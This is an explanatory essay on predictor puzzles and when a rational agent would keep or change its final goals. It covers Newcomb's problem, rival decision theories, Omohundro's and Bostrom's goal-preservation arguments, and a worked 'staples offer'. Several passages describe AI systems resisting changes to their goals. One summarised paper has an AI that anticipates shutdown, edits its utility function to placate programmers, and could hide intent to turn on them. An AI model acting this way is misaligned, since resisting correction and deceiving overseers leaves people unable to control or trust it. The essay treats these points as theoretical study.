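# Bargains with predictors and the stability of an agent's goals

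## Newcomb's problem and the case for keeping one's goals

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Several of its best-known puzzles involve a predictor, an imagined being that many writers call Omega. It forecasts what an agent will do or inspects how the agent works, in either case with known accuracy, and pays the agent according to what it finds. In most of these puzzles the payment depends on an act, and the question is which act a rational agent would perform. But a predictor could also pay an agent for having a particular goal. For example, it might offer a chess lover a fortune if she comes to care about draughts instead.

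Such an offer brings two ideas into conflict. The first, from the long debate over Newcomb's problem, is that an agent can benefit from being a certain sort of agent. The second, mostly from work on artificial intelligence (AI), is that a rational agent will normally refuse to let anything change its ultimate goals.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick made it known. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, asks the reader to imagine a being whose predictions she has enormous confidence in. It has often predicted her choices correctly and, as far as she knows, has never been wrong about them. It has also often correctly predicted the choices of other people, many of them similar to her, in the situation she is about to face. She concludes that its prediction of her choice in that situation is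 almost certainly correct.

Two boxes stand before her. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone, or she may take both. Omega has already made its prediction and acted on it: if it foresaw her taking only the opaque box, it put the million inside, and if it foresaw her taking both, it left the box empty. She knows all of this. The four possible results, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, are these:

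| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Some versions add conditions to rule out side issues. In *Newcomb's Problem*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, the transparent box may burn up if the player leaves it behind, so nobody else gets the $1,000. Omega also adds a dollar's worth of clean electricity to the world economy for every dollar it uses, so nobody else loses what the player wins. It never plays with the same person twice, so the player has no reason to take one box just to build a reputation for later.

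Suppose that Omega is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the player makes. If she takes one box she has a 99% chance of $1,000,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. If she takes both she has a 99% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of $1,001,000. Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding up gives the expected value of each choice:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $990 + $10,010 = $11,000

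This is the case for taking one box. With these payoffs, taking one box has the higher expected value whenever Omega is right more than 50.05% of the time, so the argument holds even if Omega's accuracy is far below 99%.

The argument for taking both boxes is the same however accurate Omega is. By the time the player chooses, the opaque box is already full or empty, and nothing she does can change that. If it is full, she gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking only the opaque one. If it is empty, she gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking one. Either way, taking both leaves her $1,000 better off. Decision theorists say that taking both boxes dominates taking one, because it does better in every possible state of the world. It seems obvious that a rational agent should never pass over a dominant option.

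Dominance reasoning does go wrong in some cases, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass, and also wasted effort if he is going to fail, so he had better not study. He overlooks that studying raises his chance of passing. The argument for taking two boxes has the same form, but its defenders can reply that taking one box does nothing to put the million there and is only a sign that it is there. The two sides disagree about whether a rational agent should give weight to such a sign when the agent can no longer influence what it indicates.

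In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 39.0% of respondents favoured taking two boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one. One-boxers mainly argue from results. People who take one box tend to leave rich, while people who take both tend to leave with $1,000. Two-boxers accept this but deny that it shows anything about rationality. They think Omega has set up a situation that rewards irrational people.

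One-boxers and two-boxers can be partly reconciled, in a way that bears directly on changes of goal. A person who expects to meet Newcomb's problem can prepare for it by cultivating a disposition to take one box. Omega then predicts that she will take one box, and she does so and finds the million. Someone who thinks that taking both boxes is the rational act can still endorse this preparation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the position, cultivating the disposition may be rational although the act it leads to is not. Even a strict two-boxer can therefore agree that an agent sometimes benefits from altering something about itself before the prediction is made.

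### Final goals, utility and four decision theories

In that case the player changes her habit of choice, but she still wants money. To discuss deeper changes, we need a way to describe what an agent wants. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A utility function represents an agent's final goals by giving each possible outcome a number, which is higher the more the agent wants that outcome. Expected utility is calculated in the same way as the sum above, with utilities in place of dollars. On the standard account, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility.

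That account leaves open which probabilities should go into the sum, and rival decision theories fill the gap differently. Four of them matter here.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Since the player's choice can't affect whether the opaque box contains money, a CDT agent takes both boxes.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would give it the best news about the outcome. An agent that learned it had taken only the opaque box would learn that it was very probably a millionaire, so an EDT agent takes only that box.

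Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose functional decision theory (FDT) in *Functional Decision Theory*. Under FDT, an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and choose as if it were setting that output wherever the function is computed, including inside a predictor. If Omega predicts the choice by computing the same function, then choosing one box also determines the prediction, so an FDT agent takes one box.

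An agent that uses updateless decision theory (UDT) follows the policy that looked best before it had observed anything. A policy is a rule for what the agent would do in each situation it might meet. From that starting point, a policy of taking one box is worth $990,000 and one of taking both is worth $11,000, so the agent takes one.

CDT is therefore alone in its answer to Newcomb's problem, but the other three do not agree on every problem. In medical versions of the puzzle, an underlying condition causes both an illness and an attractive but harmless habit. The standard example supposes a lesion that makes people fond of smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does not cause cancer. Giving up smoking would be evidence of better health but would not improve it. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an agent following FDT gets more utility than an evidential agent in this case,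 and more than a causal agent in Newcomb's problem. How far higher utility counts in a theory's favour is disputed, because defenders of CDT deny that getting rich from Omega is the test of a rational choice.

Newcomb's problem can arise without a being that has miraculous foresight. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people in separate rooms can each cooperate or not. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Suppose the two think alike and know it. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and David Lewis without relying on the predictor story, observed that each player then faces a Newcomb problem, because one player's cooperation is a strong sign that the other will cooperate but has no effect on whether the other does. Any agent that others can model well may face a similar problem.

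### Why an agent would normally keep its goals

The dispute over Newcomb's problem is about how an agent should serve its final goals, which don't change. The argument that a rational agent would want to keep those goals comes from a separate literature. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007) argued that AI systems capable of improving themselves would come to represent their goals as utility functions, and that almost all of them would protect those functions from modification.

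He expects utility functions because inconsistency wastes resources. He imagines a system that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It would drive round in circles, using up petrol and time, without ever improving its position by its own standards. The expected utility theorem, a result in economics, implies that an agent with no weaknesses of this kind must act as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, is more cautious about a related point. An agent with incoherent beliefs can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but if it expects to meet no such bookmaker, or never bets, it has little to gain from making its beliefs coherent. The case for keeping one's goals can still hold for a somewhat incoherent agent, provided that the agent has final goals, rates its options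 by them, and can foresee roughly what it would do if they were different.

Such an agent rates every act open to it by its current goals, and changing those goals is one of those acts. If it changed them, it would then use its skill and resources for something else, and the world would contain less of what it now wants. The change is therefore bad by the only standard the agent has, so the agent declines to make it.

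An agent deciding whether to adopt a new utility function judges the outcome by its current one, and uses the new one only to predict how it would behave. It might be perfectly satisfied after the change, since it would be pursuing its new goal and perhaps doing so very well, but that satisfaction counts in the decision only if its current goals value it. Omohundro's example is a person deciding whether to try crack cocaine for the first time. She can picture herself as an addict, possibly in total bliss, and still regard that as a terrible life, because she is judging it by her present values.

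The usual illustration of the argument is Gandhi and the pill, which appears in Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*. Gandhi does not want people to be murdered, and someone offers him a pill that he knows would make him want to kill. He refuses it because he expects that if he took it, he would commit murders and more people would die. That is reason enough to refuse, even if he does not value his own gentleness for its own sake or find the thought of being a killer repugnant. The same entry also describes a paperclip maximiser, an imagined agent that always takes the act it expects to lead to the greatest number of paperclips. It too would refuse to lose its interest in paperclips, since it would then make fewer of them.

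On this reasoning, an agent may resist even small changes to its goals. A robot that wants only to win games of chess would resist being altered to want to play draughts as well, because time spent on draughts would be time away from chess. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, uses this example to show that a modification can damage a goal without reversing it.

Bostrom argues that an agent has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them in the future. He calls this "goal-content integrity", and it applies only to final goals. An agent will often change its subordinate aims as it learns more, as when a chess player abandons a favourite opening but still wants to win. Bostrom also thinks that for software agents, keeping their goals may be more basic than survival, because a program that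 can copy itself exactly has little need to preserve any one copy as long as something with its goals continues to exist.

The claim is that an agent has a reason to keep its goals, but other reasons can outweigh it. Omohundro uses "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. According to Arbital, an agent will want to keep its preferences if it cares about consequences and broadly understands how its own code affects the world. To actually keep them, the agent also needs either skill at self-modification or enough caution to leave itself alone. A clumsy agent might damage its goals by accident while trying to make itself smarter. Later writers have tested goal preservation formally and criticized it on other grounds, but its two main proponents had already allowed for exceptions.

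### When changing a goal serves it

Bostrom lists four factors that can lead an agent to change its final goals on purpose: social signalling, social preferences, preferences about its own goals, and storage costs.

Social signalling matters when others can see an agent's goals and infer its likely behaviour from them. An agent may lose good deals because potential partners cannot trust it to keep its side. It could then make keeping its earlier commitments a final goal, something it wants for its own sake, and let the partners verify the change. Bostrom suggests that agents able to modify themselves openly in this way could use the ability to enforce deals with one another.

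Threats can work in much the same way. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, credits the idea to the researcher Carl Shulman. Retaliating against an attacker often uses up resources, and an attacker who knows this may doubt that the victim will retaliate. An agent could therefore add to its utility function a desire for revenge against anyone who harms it, even to its own detriment, and make its threat credible by revealing the change to its opponent. If the threat deters the attack, the agent never has to carry out the revenge it now wants, and its original goals are safer than before. If deterrence fails, the agent will harm itself by taking revenge that its original goals alone would not have supported.

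Bostrom uses "social preferences" to mean that other agents may have preferences about an agent's goals, apart from anything they infer about its behavior. The agent may then have reason to change its goals to satisfy those preferences or to frustrate them. Of the four factors, this is the closest to a predictor that rewards an agent for having certain goals, but Bostrom gives it only a couple of sentences.

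An agent might also have final goals about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that is moved by compassion. People seem to do something similar. In Bostrom's example, someone deciding whether to have a child may not much value the future child, or even like children, and yet predict that she will come to value the child for its own sake. He notes that she may already want to be a person who cares about another in that way, or may want the experience and social role of a parent and accept the shift in her values that comes with them. Omohundro gives a more artificial example, a system whose utility is the length of time for which its stored utility function has the value zero. Such a system does best by overwriting its utility function. He calls this example obscure and doubts that anyone would want to build such a system.

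If part of a utility function uses a lot of memory or computation, and the agent is very unlikely ever to meet a situation where that part would make a difference, deleting it frees resources for everything else the agent wants. Omohundro thought this case improbable as well.

In a note, Bostrom describes another possibility for agents that follow EDT. Such an agent might believe that others like it exist elsewhere, and that its own decisions are evidence of what they decide. It might then adopt a goal of helping them, because that would be good evidence that they had done the same for it. But he remarks that the agent could get an equivalent result without a new goal, by always acting as if it had one.

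Except for agents that already have goals about their goals, these cases keep the structure of the original argument, since the agent still judges the change by what it wants now. But the assumption that the change will leave the world with less of what the agent wants fails. Omohundro extends the point to outright bargains. A system that had become very poor might accept payment to modify its goals to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would prefer a modification that kept some of its original goals to complete destruction. He considers situations in which systems want to change their utility functions rare and artificial. A predictor's offer is certainly artificial, but it isolates the difficulty well. Gandhi was offered nothing in return for taking the pill, so we cannot infer from his refusal what he should do if he were offered something. If a predictor pays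 an agent for wanting something else, can the old goal itself give the agent good reason to change?

To judge such an offer, one must first know whether the payment depends on what the agent will do, how it decides, or what it ultimately wants. If it depends on the goal, the agent must weigh what the reward would achieve for its present goal against what it would lose by later pursuing another. Even if the gain is larger, the agent may not have reason to change, because the predictor may already have examined it, and CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT give different advice about acting after that. An agent with good reason to change its goal may still be able to win the same reward without doing so, for example by committing itself in advance to a later choice. It must also consider what it might do, once changed, with the reward and everything else in its power. Together, the answers determine to what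 extent it remains true that rational agents keep their goals.

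## What the predictor rewards

A predictor's reward could depend on an agent's act, policy, intention, method of deciding or final goal. An agent that misjudges which of these the predictor rewards may change the wrong thing about itself. A player who gave up her values to win Newcomb's million would lose far more than she needed to, but changing only her habits would win her nothing from a predictor that rewards values.

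### Acts and policies

In Newcomb's problem, Omega fills the opaque box if it foresees the player taking only that box, whatever her reasons. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, calls a problem "decision-determined" if one can describe how every agent gets its payoff without mentioning anything about the agent except its choice. Newcomb's problem, as people usually tell it, meets this condition. The player's payoff depends on her choice, both when Omega prepares the boxes and when she picks, and not separately on her age, genes or way of thinking.

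A policy covers what an agent would do in situations that may never arise. The standard example of a reward for a policy is the hitchhiker in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and he stops the only other driver there, a stranger. He offers her a great reward if she drives him home, but he can't pay until they arrive. He knows that he is "never self-denying", Parfit's term for someone who never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he would break his promise. The driver can tell too, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away when he lies, and she leaves him in the desert for the night. If he had been disposed to keep his promises even when this was worse for him, she would have taken him home.

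Parfit argues that the hitchhiker cannot simply decide to keep his promise, even though that decision would get him home, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. To make the decision, the hitchhiker would have to believe that he sometimes acts against his own interests, and this would have to be true for the driver to be convinced.

In Yudkowsky's version, the driver is as selfish as the hitchhiker. Rescuing him costs her $20 in food and petrol, and he pays her $100 if he keeps his word. She gains $80 if he pays and loses $20 if he doesn't, so on average the trip is worth making whenever she thinks the chance of payment is above 20%. His reasons for paying, moral or otherwise, don't matter to her. If his face gives away even a little about whether he would pay later, that affects his chance of rescue.

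The difference from Newcomb's problem is that Newcomb's player always gets to choose, whatever Omega has predicted. A hitchhiker whom the driver leaves behind never reaches the moment at which he could pay or refuse. She has responded to what he would have done in a situation that her own response prevents. Yudkowsky's definition, read strictly, allows only for choices that the agent does face at some point, so it has to be widened a little to cover the man in the desert. (Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational for him to pay once he is safely home, but the driver only needs to know whether he would.)

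### Intentions

The driver would lose money if she rescued a man who then changed his mind. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes an offer from an eccentric billionaire who would not mind if the person he paid did so. He shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do her no lasting harm. He will pay her $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she has every reason to trust will detect whether she has this intention. The money will reach her account hours before the time for drinking, and she is then free to change her mind and keep it.

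If she plans at midnight to take the money without drinking the toxin, she does not intend to drink it, and she gets nothing. She would happily accept a day of illness for a million dollars, so perhaps she should plan to drink it. But by ten in the morning the money will either be in her account or not, and drinking the toxin in the afternoon can't change that. She will then have a strong reason not to drink and no reason to drink, and she can see this tonight. Nor can she form the intention now and plan to drop it after midnight, because someone who plans to drop an intention doesn't really have it.

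Her son suggests that she bind herself to drinking. She could promise to drink to someone who would never release her from the promise. She could also sign an agreement giving everything she owns to the political party she likes least if she fails to drink, or hire someone to kill her if she fails. The contract forbids all of these, along with hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts. Next she looks for evidence that people who received the offer earlier won exactly when they went on to drink, which would make her situation like Newcomb's problem, but nobody has received the offer before. As midnight approaches, she is gritting her teeth and muttering that she will drink it, which is not the same as intending to.

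Kavka argues that an intention is a disposition to act, not a command one gives oneself, and that it rests on reasons for the act, meaning things about the act or its consequences that the agent values. The million dollars gives the woman a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but she has no reason to drink it. Kavka says people's reasons for acting limit what they can intend, just as their evidence limits what they can believe.

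### Methods of deciding

A predictor might also care about how an agent reaches its choice. In a case Yudkowsky calls the Alphabetical Box, a superintelligence shows a parent two boxes. Box A holds $1,000 and box B holds $2,000. The superintelligence will kill her three-year-old daughter unless she chooses by taking whichever option comes first alphabetically, and it can watch her thoughts directly. If she takes box A because she has worked out that this will save her daughter, she is choosing by consequences, and her daughter will still die.

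Yudkowsky thinks humans might have no way out of this, because they can't stop themselves from considering the consequences of their actions. An agent with access to its own source code could manage it with a small change. It would still choose whatever has the best expected consequences, except during one particular hour of one day, when it would pick between two labelled boxes alphabetically, without calculating anything. Its final goals would stay the same. The parent would still love her daughter and still prefer $2,000 to $1,000, and the change would be worth making because she loves her daughter.

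A gentler version replaces the threat with a reward. Box A is opaque and contains a million dollars if and only if the predictor believes the agent will choose by alphabetical order. The terms of the offer are clear, but people disagree about whether this kind of problem is a fair test of anyone's rationality.

A single offer can depend on both what a player chooses and how she chooses it, as in Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem. He specified in a footnote that the being leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees the player deciding by a coin toss. A player who takes only that box because her coin came up heads therefore does worse than one who takes only that box after thinking it over. Yudkowsky sets the coin-toss condition aside by assuming that the predictor forecasts coin tosses as well as everything else.

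### Final goals

Suppose that Omega approaches the paperclip maximiser from the last section. Omega announces that it will come back, inspect the agent's final goals, and give a large reward to any agent that then wants staples for their own sake. It may simply want agents that care about staples to exist, and it is not interested in how many staples the agent makes.

To win the reward, a paperclip maximiser must come to want staples for their own sake. It would not qualify by switching its factories to staples in order to win the reward and buy wire for paperclips. Nor would it qualify by sincerely resolving to make nothing but staples for ever, if it did so out of concern for paperclips. An agent that wanted staples for their own sake would win even if it had no factory, no wire and no prospect of ever making one.

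To meet this condition, the paperclip maximiser has to want something at the time of the inspection that it does not want now. Unlike the parent with the boxes, it can't meet the condition by making an hour-long exception that leaves its goals unchanged.

### Telling the offers apart

We can test whether an offer depends on an agent's goals by imagining two agents that behave identically but want different things. If the predictor would reward both equally because of how they behave, the offer is behaviour-conditional, and any agent that would behave in the right way can win, whatever it wants. If the predictor would reward only the agent with the favoured goal, the offer is goal-conditional.

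Behaviour here must include what the agents would do in situations that never come about. Otherwise the test would give the wrong result for the hitchhiker, since an honest man and a selfish one may make the same promise at the roadside. "Payment" means what the predictor hands over, regardless of how much the agent values it.

| Payment depends on | Case | What both agents do | What they want | Does the payment differ? |
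|---|---|---|---|---|
| An act | Newcomb's problem | Take only the opaque box | One wants money for herself, the other for a hospital | No |
| A policy | Parfit's hitchhiker | Pay the driver once home | One cares about honesty, the other about the driver | No |
| An intention | The toxin puzzle | Intend at midnight to drink, and drink | One enjoys being ill, the other takes pride in keeping promises to herself | No, but an agent may need a new goal to form the intention |
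| A method of deciding | The Alphabetical Box | Take box A because it comes first | One wants money, the other paperclips | No, but it would if they used different methods |
| A final goal | The staples offer | Make the same numbers of paperclips and staples | One wants paperclips, the other staples | Yes |

Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker are behaviour-conditional and the staples offer is goal-conditional, but the Alphabetical Box is neither. An agent can win without changing what it wants, but only if it takes box A for the right reason. To detect this kind of offer, we need a different comparison, between two agents that make the same choice by different methods.

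Yudkowsky's notion of a decision-determined problem is similar to the test but stricter. In such a problem, the only thing about an agent that affects its payoff is its choice, so its goals and its method of choosing don't matter. He points out that nearly all the problems in the literature are of this kind, and that writers assume this whenever they draw up a payoff table with a row for each choice. A table for the Alphabetical Box would need rows for methods, and one for the staples offer would need rows for goals.

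Two agents can have different final goals while acting alike. One may make staples because it wants them, and the other because it has concluded that making staples is the best way to get paperclips. One might doubt that their goals differ if they would do the same thing in every possible situation. On some views a utility function is only a summary of an agent's choices, so a goal-conditional offer would just be a behaviour-conditional one with an extremely long list of conditions. But a predictor that can inspect how the agents reason could tell them apart. In practice it is enough to hold fixed whatever behaviour could affect the payment.

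### Why the toxin puzzle is hard to place

The toxin puzzle gets a "no" in the table only because the comparison is between two people who have already formed the intention. Most people can't form it, and that seems to be largely because of what they want.

The billionaire is paying for the intention to drink, not for the drinking or for a final goal. A woman who sincerely intended at midnight to drink, and then knocked the vial over at breakfast, would keep her million. That he isn't paying for a final goal is clearest in a case that *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* (Rudy-Hiller, 2019) takes from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ted is under a curse that makes him drink any vial of toxin he comes across, and he controls only whether he drinks it intentionally. His intentions also stay in place until he finds a good enough reason to drop them. The offer gives him an excellent reason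 to form the intention tonight, and tomorrow he will have no reason to drop it, since he is going to drink in any case. So Ted can win the million, although he has no liking for toxin and drinking it will do him no good. If he had not formed the intention, he would have drunk the same toxin, with the same final goals, and received nothing.

Philosophers disagree about what stops ordinary people, who are not under a curse, from forming the intention. Kavka thought that nobody can intend an act while believing there will be no good reason to perform it, but Ted seems to be a counterexample. Mele thinks people can't intend to do something if they are convinced they won't even try, a conviction Ted lacks. Rudy-Hiller thinks this conviction itself needs explaining. He argues that a person can't intend an act if she believes that, when the time comes, she will have no motive that could explain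 her doing it on purpose. The motive doesn't have to justify the act, so his account allows for Ted and for people who, through weakness of will, intend to do what they know is a bad idea.

A new desire would remove the obstacle on any of these accounts. If the woman came to want to drink the toxin for its own sake, she would have a reason to drink it tomorrow, expect to try, and have a motive that explained her drinking. Rudy-Hiller therefore limits the puzzle to agents who do not enjoy suffering, because for someone who does, the illness would be a reason to drink. Kavka also has to stipulate that the woman does not take pride in never releasing herself from a promise to herself.

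With the new desire, she would drink the toxin and be ill for a day. She couldn't avoid this by planning to get rid of the desire in the morning, because she would then expect not to drink and so couldn't intend to. The billionaire might also object that giving oneself a desire is as much a trick as hiring a hypnotist. Kavka's contract lists only some of the tricks it excludes, and he was not writing about agents that can edit their own motives.

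Payment requires only an intention, but an ordinary agent that has to keep to the contract may be able to form it only by acquiring a new goal. The offer would then put almost as much pressure on its goals as the staples offer does. This assumes that the woman can't form the intention with the goals she has, which a minority of philosophers deny. Levy's *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* discusses the best-known version of their view, David Gauthier's. Gauthier argues that because it is rational to intend to drink, it is also rational to drink, and that someone who understands this can form the intention without any trick. Levy argues that this solution fails because intending to drink can be rational without drinking being rational. If Gauthier is right, the toxin puzzle is like the hitchhiker case, in which an agent can win the offer by being the sort that carries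 out its plans. The puzzle is much more like the staples offer if Levy and Kavka are right.

### Newcomb's problem does not reward different values

One-boxers and two-boxers both want money and disagree only about how to choose. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who favour taking both boxes, say in a passage Yudkowsky quotes that the two groups "both very much want to be millionaires". People who hear that Omega rewards a certain sort of person sometimes wrongly conclude that it rewards certain values, perhaps caring less about money. Defenders of taking both boxes can encourage this mistake when they complain that Omega rewards irrationality, since the complaint makes the prize sound like a payment for having something wrong with you.

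Yudkowsky also quotes an exchange invented by the philosopher James Joyce. Rachel takes the extra $1,000 and misses out on the million, while Irene leaves the $1,000 and gets rich. Rachel admits she wishes she were more like Irene, but still thinks taking the $1,000 was right for someone in her position. Yudkowsky remarks that Rachel wishes only to be someone who takes a single box, not to have Irene's genes or way of thinking. She doesn't need Irene's values, since both women already want the same thing.

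A player could also win by acquiring a new goal. If she came to hate transparent boxes, she would leave the transparent box behind, Omega would foresee this, and she would find the million. But the hatred would help only by changing what she did, and a firm habit of taking one box would work just as well. The staples offer is different because no habit can substitute for the goal.

An agent's values affect what the million is worth to it. Yudkowsky imagines a follower of CDT who values clear thinking above everything else and scorns Omega's money as a bribe. Omega would still pay this agent on the same terms as anyone else.

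### When a predictor has to infer an agent's goals

Omega can read an agent's goals directly. A weaker predictor might announce that it pays agents that want staples, but be able to judge them only by their behaviour. It would then pay any agent that acted as if it wanted staples, including a paperclip maximiser that made staples for as long as the predictor was watching. Whatever the predictor says, its offer is behaviour-conditional, and an agent that gave up its goal to win the reward would have done so needlessly.

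A predictor's good track record does not show whether it reads goals or infers them. Yudkowsky illustrates the general point with a story about two vaccines. Nearly everyone has chosen vaccine A and been ill for a week, and the few who chose B were ill for a month. By coincidence, everyone who chose B had the one of two genotypes that reacts badly to it. People with the other genotype would have been ill for just a day. Going by the record alone, the length of the illness seems to depend only on the choice, and one has to know how the vaccines work to see otherwise. Similarly, a predictor may have been right about staples thousands of times because it has only met agents that made no attempt to mislead it. Its accuracy with those agents is little evidence of how well it would predict a good imitator.

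*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that wants only paperclips and expects its programmers to switch it off. It considers promising to look after their welfare, but it sees that it would break the promise once it was out of danger, and that they would probably realise this. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what its programmers want. This may not be enough to reassure them, because an AI waiting for a chance to turn on them would behave just as well in the meantime. It therefore also rewrites its code to make its goals easier for people to read. Miller and colleagues conclude that others will treat an agent differently for having changed its utility function only if they can at least partly observe the change.

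But even a predictor that can read an AI's goals may not be rewarding the AI for having them. In another of their examples, an AI promises to reward a person, Alice, if she is nice to it, and visibly gives itself a strong dislike of breaking its word so that she can believe the promise. This is social signalling in Bostrom's sense, since Alice looks at the AI's goals only to find out whether it will reward her. She might be just as happy if the AI left her reward with a third party who was certain to hand it over. A predictor that wanted lovers of staples to exist would not accept such a substitute.

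## Whether the offer pays by the agent's present goal

To decide whether to accept the staples offer, the paperclip maximiser should compare how many paperclips there would be if it accepted and if it refused. This calculation is short, given a few assumptions.

### The staples offer in numbers

Left to itself, the agent would make 1,000 paperclips (V). Omega will scan the agent at noon and make 10,000 paperclips (R) if the scan finds that the agent wants staples. The agent chooses in the morning whether to change its goal, so any change takes effect before the scan. The scan is right with probability a, whichever goal the agent then has. If the agent has changed its goal, it will use all its wire for staples and make no paperclips. We assume for now that it won't destroy any either.

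The expected numbers of paperclips are:

- if it changes its goal: aR
- if it keeps its goal: V + (1 − a)R

The term (1 − a)R is there because the scan may mistake an unchanged agent for a lover of staples, in which case Omega makes the paperclips anyway. Changing pays when aR is greater than V + (1 − a)R, which rearranges to:

a > 1/2 + V/(2R)

With these numbers the break-even accuracy is 1/2 + 1,000/20,000, or 0.55.

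| Accuracy of the scan | Paperclips if it changes | Paperclips if it keeps its goal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| 55% | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| 90% | 9,000 | 2,000 |
| 99% | 9,900 | 1,100 |

At 55% accuracy, changing its goal raises the agent's chance of winning the 10,000-paperclip prize from 45% to 55%. That increase is worth 1,000 paperclips in expectation, the same number the agent gives up when it stops making its own.

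If V is larger than R, the agent does worse by accepting, however accurate the scan is. Changing its goal brings at most R and keeping it brings at least V, so an agent that could make 12,000 paperclips by itself would lose 2,000 by accepting, even if Omega never made a mistake. The prize has to be larger for an agent that can do more for its goal by itself.

The same formula applies to Newcomb's problem. With V = $1,000 and R = $1,000,000, it gives 0.5005, the threshold given earlier for taking one box. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, writes the threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. Lewis was a two-boxer, but the two-boxers' argument does not apply to the noon scan, because the agent's choice affects what the scan finds. Causal and evidential decision theorists can therefore both accept the calculation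 above, though they would disagree if Omega made its prediction before the agent chose.

Lewis's version also allows for a predictor that recognises one sort of agent better than another. He averages the probability of a correct prediction if the player takes the thousand and the probability of a correct prediction if she declines it. Suppose the scan recognises every lover of staples but mistakes a paperclip maximiser for one 30% of the time. Its average accuracy is 85%, well above 55%, and the agent expects 10,000 paperclips from changing its goal and 4,000 from keeping it. A scan that classified everything as a lover of staples would also recognise every real one, but its average accuracy would be only 50%, and the agent could get 11,000 paperclips by keeping its goal.

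So far each extra paperclip has counted as much as the one before. Lewis notes that if additional money matters less to someone who already has a lot, r is somewhat higher than the ratio of the sums, which also makes the break-even point somewhat higher. For example, if the agent's utility were the square root of the number of paperclips, 10,000 paperclips would be worth only about three times as much to it as 1,000. The scan would then have to be about 61% accurate for the agent to break even.

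### Three ways to value the change

The calculation assumes that the agent values outcomes by the number of paperclips, while correctly predicting that it will stop making them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) show how much depends on these assumptions in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, each action combines an act in the world with a choice of the utility function the agent will have at the next step. They define three ways for an agent to value such actions, called ignorant, hedonistic and realistic.

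An ignorant agent values the future by its current utility function but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now. Suppose the scan is perfect and the agent that could make 12,000 paperclips by itself is ignorant. It would expect 22,000 paperclips from changing: 10,000 from Omega and 12,000 from its own factory. It would accept and end up with only the 10,000 from Omega.

A hedonistic agent values each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. It would value future staples if it would want them by then, so it might accept Omega's offer even without a prize. But wanting staples would not be its best choice, since Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent can do no better than to adopt a utility function that gives every possible situation the highest score.

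A realistic agent evaluates a change with its current utility function and foresees how the change would affect its later behaviour. It would compare 10,000 paperclips with 12,000 and refuse. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent with an optimal starting policy makes only modifications that are harmless by its original utility function. The table above shows that accepting Omega's original offer can bring thousands more paperclips, yet this result seems to prove that the agent should refuse that offer too.

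The proof assumes that what the agent observes does not depend on how it has modified itself, and Omega violates this assumption. Everitt and colleagues describe the assumption as mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. It lets them compare two agents that perform the same act in the world, one of which also modifies itself for the worse. Since the world responds to both in the same way, the modification can only damage later choices. With Omega watching, the agent that modifies itself gets 10,000 paperclips and the other probably does not. The realistic way of valuing actions still makes sense here, but it no longer always favours keeping the goal.

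Earlier formal work also allows an agent to accept such an offer. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) concludes that an agent will not choose to modify its utility function, and cites a similar result by Jürgen Schmidhuber about the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. According to Schmidhuber's result, the machine can rewrite its utility function only if it first proves the change "useful according to the present utility function". A Gödel machine designed to maximize paperclips could meet this requirement if it could prove that Omega's scan was accurate enough.

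### Harm done by the new goal

An agent that wants staples has a use for paperclips, since it can melt them down for metal. Let D be the number of paperclips it will destroy on average after changing its goal. Changing then yields aR − D, and the break-even accuracy becomes:

a > 1/2 + (V + D)/(2R)

If D is 4,000, the change is worth making only if the scan is more than 75% accurate. If D is 9,000 or more, the change is not worth making at any accuracy.

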